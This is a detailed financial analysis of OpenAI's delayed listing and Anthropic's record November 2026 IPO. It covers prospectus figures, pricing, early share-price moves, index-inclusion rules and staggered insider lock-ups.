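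OpenAI did worse than its rivals in the same market that autumn, as would be expected if investors had doubts about the company itself. Enthusiasm for AI was cooling, and expectations for Anthropic's valuation had dropped by about 25%. OpenAI lowered its own price by less than that and found far fewer buyers. Comparing an expected valuation with an asking price gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that OpenAI was asking too much for a company with its losses. Investors made the same complaint to the Financial Times, and also complained about how little they could see of its accounts. In earlier rounds since ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had usually been able to raise more than it sought.

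These doubts do less to explain what happened in June. OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round less than three months earlier, and its sales were growing fast. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said that annualized revenue had risen 20% between June and July. The two flat months and the confusion over the $70 billion both came after the first reports of a delay, and Altman had already ruled out a 2026 offering before the flat months began.

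The June evidence best fits the explanation that OpenAI delayed by choice. When it announced its filing, OpenAI warned that it might stay private for a while, and it had not tried and failed to sell shares to the public. It also seems to have had enough money to wait. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and The Information reported that it expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years.

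But OpenAI's decision to wait was partly about price, and sellers wait for a better price when buyers may not pay it today. Altman's reported minimum valuation of $1 trillion does not fully explain the delay. By November, private investors had accepted a valuation well above that, and OpenAI still did not move its listing forward. Either price had never been the only reason, or OpenAI did not expect the stock market to value the company as highly as the few private investors who had bought 1% of it.

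Waiting also has drawbacks. It may delay the conditional $35 billion from Amazon, which is more than OpenAI set out to raise in September. If the private round closes at a $1.25 trillion valuation, an IPO at a lower valuation would leave the newest investors with a paper loss. That would make it harder for OpenAI to accept a discount that might attract more buyers.

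## How did Anthropic's offering go?

Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of stock in November 2026, more than any other company has raised in an IPO, while OpenAI was still struggling to raise $20 billion privately. The market had been falling for weeks, yet Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, and at a higher price. The shares fell below the $83 offering price within a week, then rose to about 45% above it by 4 December.

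### What the prospectus showed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November and began its roadshow on 10 November, as soon as the SEC's 15-day rule allowed.

News reports put Anthropic's losses at anywhere from $567 million to $104 billion. The figures cover different periods, and some are net losses while others are operating losses. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the operating loss for the third quarter alone. The research firm Sacra separates out the accounting charges that explain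 most of the difference.

| $ billion, 2026 | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |
| Accounting charges included in the net loss | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |

The charges come mainly from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, and it was only about 4 cents per dollar of revenue over the nine months.

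Anthropic also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the first half, which excludes charitable contributions and the cost of paying employees in stock. Stock pay gives employees part of the company at the other shareholders' expense, so excluding it makes Anthropic's results look better. Cash flow is harder to inflate, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months.

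Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but growth slowed to 47% in the third. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching program. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

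Computing is the bigger worry, because Anthropic will need more of it every quarter. Sacra's ratios imply that spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, faster than revenue grew. Annualized revenue kept rising in the autumn, from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

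### How much depends on a few customers?

Nolan reported that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Thomas Terrats, who runs the software company Vessel, wrote that two clients supplied nearly a quarter (Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). Both can be true for the same period only if the third, fourth and fifth largest customers supplied far less revenue than the top two, so Terrats may have used a different period.

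Anthropic has many customers beyond those few. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Customers who were already buying a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract, so they could cut back quickly.

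Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers. Anthropic counts these sales in full, which makes its revenue look larger than it would under OpenAI's method. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is about $2 billion of nine months' sales that it might have had to turn away.

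### What will the money pay for?

Anthropic will probably spend most of the money on computing power. It had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, noted that these included up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX through 2029. In May the two companies' agreements had been worth nearly $45 billion.

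Anthropic did not need the IPO to pay its bills for the next year. About $70 billion of the commitments fell due within 12 months, and it already had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The offering and a private sale alongside it brought in almost $118 billion more before fees. The total, about $249 billion, covers a little over a quarter of the commitments. Anthropic will have to cover the rest from future revenue, borrowing or further stock sales.

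### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

In September some news outlets expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion. By late October the reported range was $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. AI stocks fell sharply after the midterm elections, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5% in the first week of November. When Anthropic opened its roadshow the following Tuesday, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

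The night before the roadshow, the 22 banks running the sale received a document that listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80. Anthropic then told them that the figures were inaccurate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). At the top of the range, those terms would have raised about $69 billion, compared with $64 billion under the terms Anthropic published the next morning. The document may have contained a mistake, or Anthropic may have changed its mind overnight about how much it could sell.

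Eight days later, on 18 November, Anthropic sold far more stock than either version had proposed, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). There were 19% more shares than in the roadshow terms and the price was 6% above the top of the range, so the base offering grew from at most $64.4 billion to $81.3 billion. All 155 million extra shares were newly issued, so the money for them went to Anthropic.

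Anthropic increased the size of the offering so late that it had to register the additional shares on the day of the pricing. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relayed a CNBC report, multiplied the new price by the old count of 825 million shares to get $68.5 billion.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to US$83 a share* (2026). That was 55% more than in its private round in May, and the bottom of the range that newspapers had reported in October. Anthropic had set its official price range during a sell-off. The final price was above that range, which is normally a sign of strong demand, but it recovered only some of the value Anthropic had given up when it set the range.

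Investors valued Anthropic at between 18 and 19 times its annualized revenue, compared with about 95 times for SpaceX in June. OpenAI sought 25 times in its private round, or about 18 if its sales are counted by Anthropic's method. By that method, the two AI developers had similar valuations relative to sales, though OpenAI was losing far more money.

### Who ordered the shares?

Investors had ordered about six times the stock on offer by 12 November, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026). Four days later, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) put orders at nearly seven times the supply. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reported a final total of almost $500 billion. That was only about six times the base offering, because the offering had grown.

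Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, thinks oversubscription figures are almost meaningless (Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*). The banks choose the size of the offering, help to set the price, collect the orders and then leak the result. The orders are not binding, so investors can inflate them freely. Kedrosky himself once bid for the entire Facebook IPO. The most extreme example of oversubscription is the Chinese robot maker Unitree, which listed in August 2026 after individuals ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. Its stock fell 46% from its opening high within a week.

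Even after that fall, Unitree's shares were worth nearly four times the offering price. The orders exaggerated demand, but buyers clearly wanted far more stock at the offering price than Unitree was selling. Kedrosky is right that nobody should read $500 billion of orders as money waiting to be spent. The late increase in both the price and size of Anthropic's offering is better evidence of demand, because investors could pad their orders at no cost, but the banks had to find buyers who would pay for all 980 million shares at $83.

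Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The full 20% of the base offering would be about $16 billion of stock, slightly more than individuals received from SpaceX. Individuals in Europe could also apply, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic's co-founders sold 23.6 million shares for nearly $2 billion, about 2% of the offering. Heavy selling by insiders can be a sign that a stock is too expensive, but this was a very small amount for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

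New shareholders got little say in how Anthropic is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

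### The $26 billion from suppliers

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the offering price in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC. Nvidia was to buy about $10 billion of it. The companies received Class N shares, which have no votes but generally turn into Class A shares when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

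Some reports say Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November because they include this private sale. The combined total was $119.5 billion, with $93.5 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from the seven companies (Anthropic, 2026). Excluding the proceeds from the founders' shares, Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees.

The private sale is weaker evidence of Anthropic's appeal to ordinary investors. The buyers had agreed to pay whatever the IPO price turned out to be, so their orders don't show whether they thought $83 was a good price. Most of them also make or supply the chips and data centers that Anthropic pays for. Google alone can expect about $121 billion from its cloud contract with Anthropic, so it has a reason to keep Anthropic well funded even if the shares do poorly.

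It did, however, reduce the amount the company had to raise from other investors. To raise the same $119.5 billion without it, Anthropic would have had to sell 28% more shares to the public in a weak market.

### Which offering holds the record?

For one day, whether Anthropic's IPO was the biggest ever depended on whether people counted SpaceX's over-allotment option. When trading began on 19 November, Anthropic had sold $81.3 billion of stock. That was more than SpaceX's base offering of $75 billion but less than the $85.7 billion SpaceX had raised including the option. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) used the base figure.

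On 20 November Anthropic announced that its banks had used their option in full and bought all 147 million extra shares, which brought the IPO to $93.5 billion. 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, compared this with the like-for-like figure of $85.7 billion for SpaceX and called Anthropic's IPO the largest in history. Without the founders' shares, Anthropic's total falls to $91.6 billion, which is still more than SpaceX's.

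| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $135, fixed in advance | $83, above a range of $70 to $78 |
| Base offering | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Total with over-allotment option | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Valuation at the offering price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Share of the company sold in the IPO | 4.9% | About 6.3% |
| Orders | More than $350 billion | Nearly $500 billion |
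| First day's close | 19% above the offering price | 17% above the offering price |
| 4 December | 2% below the offering price | About 45% above the offering price |

SpaceX had a slightly higher valuation when it listed, but Anthropic raised more money because it sold a larger stake.

### What happened to the share price?

Anthropic's shares went through a boom, a slump and a recovery in 11 days of trading.

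| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the $83 offering price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, before the market opened | $84.51 | +2% |
| 20 November, later price | $88.30 | +6% |
| By 26 November (Thanksgiving) | Below $83 | |
| High, reached by 4 December | $123.20 | +48% |
| 4 December | About $120 | About +45% |

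The jump at the opening resembled SpaceX's in June and probably had the same cause, a small float and many unfilled orders (roughly $400 billion in Anthropic's case). The first trade valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion, briefly matching the valuation newspapers had predicted in September.

Anthropic's shares fell 13% within a few hours that Thursday, from $111.50 to $97.17. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. The weak market probably explains part of the fall, but a bad day for the indexes would normally cause a much smaller one. Some buyers had presumably paid too much in the first rush, as they had with SpaceX.

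The next morning the shares fell another 13% before the market opened, just as Anthropic was announcing that its banks had used the over-allotment option. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out that by taking the extra shares from the company, the banks gave up the chance to support the price by buying them in the market. The banks had 30 days to choose but did so after one day of trading.

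If the banks had already sold the extra shares, the announcement did not add to the supply of stock, so it is a poor explanation for the fall on 20 November. It mattered more the following week, when the price went below $83 and the banks no longer had up to 147 million shares to buy back. Anthropic's new shareholders had therefore lost a possible buyer for up to $12.2 billion of stock, the extra amount Anthropic had received.

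People who bought Anthropic's shares at the opening lost more than a quarter of their money within a week. By Thanksgiving, critics were calling the IPO a bust, and at least one compared it to a "rug pull", a cryptocurrency fraud in which promoters take investors' money and disappear. The comparison was unfair, since Anthropic had published its accounts and its founders had sold very little.

Then the shares rose by more than 40% from their low. Some of this was probably a general recovery, because SpaceX's shares also rose 6% when the market reopened after Thanksgiving. But SpaceX's shares soon lost part of that gain while Anthropic's climbed to $123.20, so most of the rise was specific to Anthropic. No single piece of news clearly accounts for it, though the small float probably made it larger.

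Terrats thinks two weeks is too short to judge the IPO, and that the IPO suits investors who expect Anthropic to be one of the few AI developers that succeed. Terrats's company, Vessel, builds its products on Anthropic's models, so it depends on Anthropic doing well. But Terrats also notes, as an argument against investing, that 11 of the 15 largest US IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offering price a year later.

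Investors who bought Anthropic shares at the first trade were up about 8% on 4 December, while those who did the same with SpaceX in June were down 12%. At $120 a share, the seven technology companies' $26 billion stake in Anthropic was worth almost $38 billion.

The recovery also revives the complaint that Anthropic sold its shares too cheaply. The 1.127 billion shares in the IPO were worth about $42 billion more on 4 December than investors had paid for them, though a week earlier they had been worth less. Nobody could have known on 18 November which of those prices to aim for, and if the IPO had been priced at $100, the banks' clients would have been furious at Thanksgiving.

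### Was demand still strong five months after SpaceX?

Demand for Anthropic's stock was strong despite poor market conditions. By 6 November the Nasdaq was about 13% below its October record. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and rising interest rates threatened data center companies that relied on debt. Investors who had bought SpaceX stock in June had gained little. Anthropic still found buyers for a fifth more stock than it had first offered, at a higher price.

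By then, SpaceX and Anthropic had raised about $205 billion between them, including the private sale to Anthropic's suppliers. Yardeni and Gabaix had assumed in their forecasts that all three companies together would raise about $200 billion, but OpenAI had not yet sold any shares to the public.

The weak market affected the price more than the amount raised. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of up to $2 trillion and accepted $1.5 trillion, or 25% less. A shortage of willing buyers could explain the discount, but slower growth in the third quarter and fears of stricter regulation would also have lowered the valuation, even if SpaceX had never gone public. The return to about $2.2 trillion by 4 December suggests that much of the discount came from investors' nervousness during a few weeks in November rather than a lasting lack of money.

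## Who has to buy after the first day, and who may sell?

Shares in SpaceX and Anthropic jumped on their first day of trading because many investors wanted them and few were available. Over the following year, index funds and existing shareholders change that balance. Index funds hold the stocks in a published index in the same proportions, so they have to buy a company's shares once it joins their index, whatever the price. Employees, founders and early backers own most of each company and may sell as their lock-ups end.

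### How quickly can a new stock join an index?

Some of the main index providers used to make newly listed companies wait for months before adding them to their indexes. In the spring of 2026, with SpaceX about to list at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, Nasdaq and FTSE Russell adopted fast-entry rules that cut the wait for the largest new stocks to a few weeks or less. S&P Dow Jones Indices considered similar exceptions for the S&P 500 but rejected them.

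The Nasdaq-100 tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Until the end of April it required a float of at least 10%, which would have excluded SpaceX. The rules that Nasdaq (2026) introduced on 1 May include no minimum float and no profit test. A newly listed company now qualifies for fast entry if its total value would rank among the 40 largest in the index. Nasdaq checks the ranking after the seventh trading day, announces the result after the tenth and normally adds the stock after the fifteenth.

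Most indexes weight a company by the value of its float. The Nasdaq-100 uses the value of all its listed shares, so funds that track the index could have to buy a large part of a very small float. To prevent this, Nasdaq now caps a company's weight at three times its float, after first proposing five times (Nasdaq, 2026). A company with a 5% float enters at 15% of its listed value, and the cap no longer lowers a company's weight once its float reaches a third of its listed shares. The new rule is easier on a company like SpaceX than the 10% minimum was, but stricter than the rules before June 2024, when every company entered at its full listed value.

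FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 index of large US companies, announced on 26 May that a very large IPO can join the index after its fifth trading day (*Market Consultation*, 2026). The shares on sale must be worth more than the entire 500th-largest US company, which was worth $17.5 billion at the June 2025 review. No IPO in the previous five years would have qualified, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). The public must also hold at least 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes, but a company now has 12 months to meet these minimums if lock-ups are the only obstacle.

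The S&P 500 is much harder to join. A company must have traded for 12 months and have a float of at least 10%. It must also have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) asked investors whether to cut the wait to six months and waive the other two tests for the largest companies. On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX began trading, it kept all three rules.

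It did relax the rules for its total-market indexes, which are meant to cover almost every US stock. Since 8 June, a company with a float below 10% can join if the float is worth at least a tenth as much as the 100th-largest company. SpaceX's float, worth $86 billion at the offer price, easily passes. Morningstar's US indexes, formerly known as CRSP, needed no change because they had long admitted IPOs within five trading days, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026).

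| Index | Wait for a very large IPO | Profit test | Minimum float | Weight of a small float | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | None | None | Up to three times the float | Yes |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | Latest quarter, and last four combined | 10% | Float | No |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | None | 5%, within 12 months | Float | Yes |
| S&P Total Market | 5 business days after S&P's announcement | None | 10%, or a float of high enough value | Float | Yes |

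The changes also involved business interests. The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March that SpaceX's advisers had asked Nasdaq and other providers for faster entry to their indexes. Nasdaq owns both the exchange and the index, so a rule that appeals to large companies can also bring it listings. FTSE Russell does not run the exchange where SpaceX listed, and it said its clients had asked it to consider fast entry. Its decision suggests that there was a case for the change apart from Nasdaq's business interests, namely that an index without one of the country's largest companies is a poor measure of the market.

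### When did SpaceX and Anthropic join?

| Index | SpaceX, first traded 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, first traded 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 | After the close on 26 June | Due after the close on 11 December |
| MSCI's large-company indexes | 29 June | 1 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 7 July | Due before the open on 21 December |
| S&P 500 | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

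SpaceX's Russell and MSCI dates come from Asianet Newsable (2026), which quoted FTSE Russell's notice. SpaceX's Nasdaq date comes from razomua.media's *SpaceX enters Nasdaq 100 just 15 trading days after IPO*, and Anthropic's MSCI date comes from EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

Anthropic has to wait longer than SpaceX did to join the Nasdaq-100 because its fifteenth trading day, 10 December, falls in the month of the index's annual review, and Nasdaq's rules then move a new company's entry to the review. The Russell date also coincides with a scheduled review. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quoted Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg, who thought the delay would make a squeeze on the share price slightly less likely.

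The profit test could keep both companies out of the S&P 500 beyond the 12-month wait. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) reports that analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027. If they are right, SpaceX may have to wait until it reports its full-year results in early 2028.

Anthropic's nine-month net loss of $104 billion, which looks like a bigger obstacle because S&P counts the accounting charges that caused most of it, will have dropped out of the calculation by November 2027. The last four quarters will then run from October 2026 to September 2027, so Anthropic could qualify with a modest profit if it records no more charges of the same kind.

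### How much do index funds have to buy?

Nasdaq's own example can be used to estimate how much Anthropic stock Nasdaq-100 funds would buy. In March, a company with a capped value of $180 billion would have made up about 1% of the index. More than $800 billion is invested in products that follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). The table values Anthropic at its offering price and assumes that only the shares sold in the IPO, including the over-allotment option, count as float.

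| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the float | 1.127 billion shares × $83 | $93.5 billion |
| Value that sets the weight | 3 × $93.5 billion | $281 billion |
| Weight in the index | $281 billion ÷ $180 billion × 1% | 1.6% |
| Amount the funds must buy | 1.6% of $800 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Share of the float they must buy | $12.5 billion ÷ $93.5 billion | 13% |

Unless investors are adding money, the funds pay for these shares by selling about 1.6% of everything else they own. A fund with $1,000 of Microsoft stock would sell $16 of it.

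JPMorgan's estimate of more than $12 billion, reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is close to this result. Others are much lower. Inquisitr reported market estimates of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from the Invesco QQQ fund alone, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated $4.6 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*. These figures imply that Anthropic will make up 0.6% to 0.75% of the index. The difference probably comes from how analysts turn the capped value into a weight, because the July estimate for SpaceX was also low, at $4.3 billion, or 5% of its float. The rise in Anthropic's share price to about $120 raises the dollar cost but hardly affects the percentage of the float that funds need.

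A total-market index fund that owns 3% of the float of every other US company needs 3% of Anthropic's float. At the offering price, Anthropic's whole float is 0.13% of the $70 trillion market, so an investor with $10,000 in the fund ends up with about $13 of Anthropic. FTSE Russell had estimated a similar weight for SpaceX, 0.11% of the Russell 1000. Writing for Morningstar in *What Anthropic’s IPO Means for Your Index Fund*, McCann (2026) therefore expected the large IPOs to have little effect on most index funds at first.

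The purchases are small relative to the funds' total holdings but large relative to the number of shares sold. Shortly before the IPO, Berenberg estimated that funds tracking the main indexes could together buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic stock in the first month. The research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold. The two estimates agree, because Anthropic was then planning to raise at most $64 billion, and $19 billion is about 30% of that. If the 29% also holds for the larger offering that followed, index funds will need to buy about 327 million shares.

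### Did fast entry hurt index investors?

Some of the investors Nasdaq consulted opposed a shorter wait, according to its summary of responses (Nasdaq, 2026). They thought the market would have less time to settle on a sensible price and that index money could flow into unproven or overvalued stocks. Parekh, a technology writer, compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because they have to buy the stock at any price.

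The fall in SpaceX's share price supports the critics. Funds that bought at about $170, the price at the end of June, had lost about 22% on those shares by 4 December. But given SpaceX's weight in the Russell 1000, that loss would cost someone with $10,000 in a fund tracking the index less than $5. Investors in Nasdaq-100 funds were more exposed because of the three-times rule.

Buying Anthropic early has paid off so far. The shares traded at about $92 on the morning before they joined MSCI's indexes and had risen by about 30% by the end of that week. Two stocks can't show whether early entry is good for index investors. But very large IPOs have a poor first-year record, which is a reason to think S&P's 12-month wait will save its followers money more often than it costs them.

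### When can Anthropic's insiders sell?

A standard lock-up would have kept all of Anthropic's insiders from selling until the middle of May 2027. Anthropic instead made their shares sellable in stages, starting on the first day. The dates and share counts in the table come from its prospectus, as summarised in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The other columns are derived from these figures.

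| Date | Shares that become sellable, up to | Value at $120 a share | Total that can trade | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $38 billion | 1.44 billion | 28% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $36 billion | 1.75 billion | 21% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $36 billion | 2.05 billion | 17% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $42 billion | 2.40 billion | 17% |
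| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $42 billion | 2.75 billion | 15% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $204 billion | About 4.5 billion | 62% |

After that, more shares can be sold about every two weeks after each earnings report until none are locked up. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue for stock options and convertible notes. More than 12 billion will still be locked up after the last release in the table.

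At $120 a share, each release in the table is worth more than Saudi Aramco raised in its record IPO of 2019. These values are upper limits on sales, since many owners will keep their shares. Some of the largest owners, such as Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to Anthropic, have business reasons to stay invested.

The first release may help to explain the stock's difficult debut. Current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the day trading began. That was on top of the 980 million in the base offering. Investors traded 857 million shares that day as the price fell from its opening high. Employees who had waited years to sell may well have done so at a third above the offering price. Nobody outside the company knows how many did, because trading volume does not identify the sellers.

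The release on 15 December comes between Anthropic's entry into the Russell 1000 and its entry into the Nasdaq-100. It covers up to 303 million shares, close to the 327 million that index funds would need in total, based on Intropic's percentage. Funds that track MSCI's indexes have already bought their shares, so the release could exceed what the remaining funds need, but only if most of the owners sell.

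MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer argued on 20 November that the growing supply would probably push the price down if insiders sold. The shares stood at $88.30 that day and gained more than a third over the next two weeks. The gain does not refute him, because none of the releases he was worried about had happened yet, but it shows that investors who had read the published schedule were still willing to pay $120.

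### What happened when SpaceX's lock-ups began to end?

SpaceX also staggered its lock-ups. The first release came in August, in the same week as its quarterly results (Russell Investments, 2026). In May, FTSE Russell had described the lock-up periods in the prospectus as 180 to 366 days, which would end between 9 December 2026 and 13 June 2027 if counted from the first day of trading. The August release therefore came about four months before the usual 180 days were up. Insiders and early backers held about 95% of the company in June, roughly 19 times as much as the public could trade.

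The first releases do not appear to have lowered SpaceX's share price for long. On 4 December the shares were less than 2% below their price in mid-July, before the first release, even though technology stocks had fallen sharply in the meantime.

There are three reasons not to conclude that the releases had no effect. Part of the fall between June and July may have come from investors anticipating them. Index funds may also have bought some of the released shares. And holders who become free to sell do not necessarily do so. Executives and directors have to report their trades, but most employees and smaller backers do not, so the total sold is hard to establish.

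*The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 ordinary lock-ups and found that, over the three days around the expiry, prices fell by an average of 1.5% relative to what would otherwise be expected. Trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. Prices fell more at companies backed by venture capital firms, which sold more aggressively than executives did.

An effect of 1.5% would be almost impossible to detect in SpaceX's shares, which rose 6% in one session after Thanksgiving. The effect could also be larger for SpaceX than for the average company, because it has venture capital backers and so many locked-up shares relative to its float. Judging by the price history, the first releases probably did not have a very large effect. That history is much weaker evidence about the releases still to come, which will test demand more severely if the longer lock-ups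 cover most of the shares.

### Does a staggered lock-up spread out the supply?

Staggering the end of the lock-up spreads out the supply of shares, but it also lets insiders start selling sooner. By the time Anthropic's annual results are out, insiders will have been free to sell about 3.3 billion shares, three times as many as the company sold in its IPO. Under a standard lock-up, they could not have sold any until May. But a standard lock-up would also have made some 15 billion shares sellable on a single day.

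Releasing the shares in stages lets investors see how many owners sell before the next release. If only a tenth of the owners sell on 15 December, buyers can be less cautious about January's release. If most of them sell, the price has time to adjust before then. With a single expiry date, investors would have to guess all the owners' intentions at once.

Staggering the dates when holders can sell does not reduce the number of shares that other investors may eventually have to buy. It may also barely change the total fall in price, because the schedule is public and investors can sell ahead of it, as in Gabaix and Koijen's model. If so, the main benefit of staggering is preventing disorderly trading around a single date.

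Index funds will absorb part of the new supply, but with a delay. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell add locked-up shares to a company's float only at the next quarterly review after the lock-up ends. S&P can phase in a large increase more gradually if it would disrupt the market. The shares that Anthropic's insiders can sell from 15 December to 2 February should therefore lead to more index buying in March.

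The four releases in that period cover about 1.31 billion shares. If index funds again need 29% of them, they will buy 380 million. At $120 a share, other investors would need up to $112 billion to buy the remaining 930 million, more than they paid in the IPO. The actual amount will be smaller because some owners will not sell.

Index funds may absorb less of the 1.7 billion shares released after the annual results. Anthropic has about 7.7 billion Class A shares, and the February release could take its float above a third of that number. Nasdaq's cap would then no longer apply, and the company's weight would depend on all its listed shares. Nasdaq-100 funds would not have to buy more after further releases, except when owners of unlisted Class N shares convert them to Class A to sell.

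S&P 500 funds will not be able to help either. They will not have to buy Anthropic until November 2027 at the earliest, when most of the scheduled releases should be over. The wait protects those funds from early price swings, but it also keeps some of the market's largest buyers away while insiders are free to sell the most stock.

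## Did the large offerings hurt other share sales and other stocks?

Companies other than SpaceX raised more money in US IPOs in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But fewer of them went public, and the decline was steepest after June. The stock market rose to a record in early October and then fell. The large offerings may have made the fall a little worse, but they added too little stock to explain most of it, and the timing fits other causes better.

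### Did other companies find buyers?

The second quarter of 2026 was the best for IPO proceeds since 2021, even without SpaceX, according to the *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) by Renaissance Capital, a research firm that specializes in IPOs. Its count leaves out companies worth less than $50 million and SPACs, shell companies that list to buy a private business. Yet in June, as that quarter was ending, the head of Databricks called 2026 "a terrible year to go public", Semafor reported.

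| Quarter | Number of IPOs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 53 | $8.5 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 44 | $7.0 billion |
| July to September 2025 | 64 | $15.3 billion |
| October to December 2025 | 41 | $13.2 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 34 | $9.9 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 48 | $104.9 billion |
| April to June 2026, without SpaceX | 47 | $29.9 billion |

The other 47 companies raised three times as much as all the IPOs of the previous quarter, and nine of them raised at least $1 billion each. The money went mainly to AI infrastructure, defense, energy and biotechnology.

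Companies that went public in the second quarter of 2026 don't seem to have underpriced their shares more than usual. If crowding out had forced them to accept lower prices, buyers would probably have made unusually large gains. IPOs of $100 million or more gained an average of 16% from their offering prices that quarter. The larger IPOs of 2025 had gained an average of 18%, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review*.

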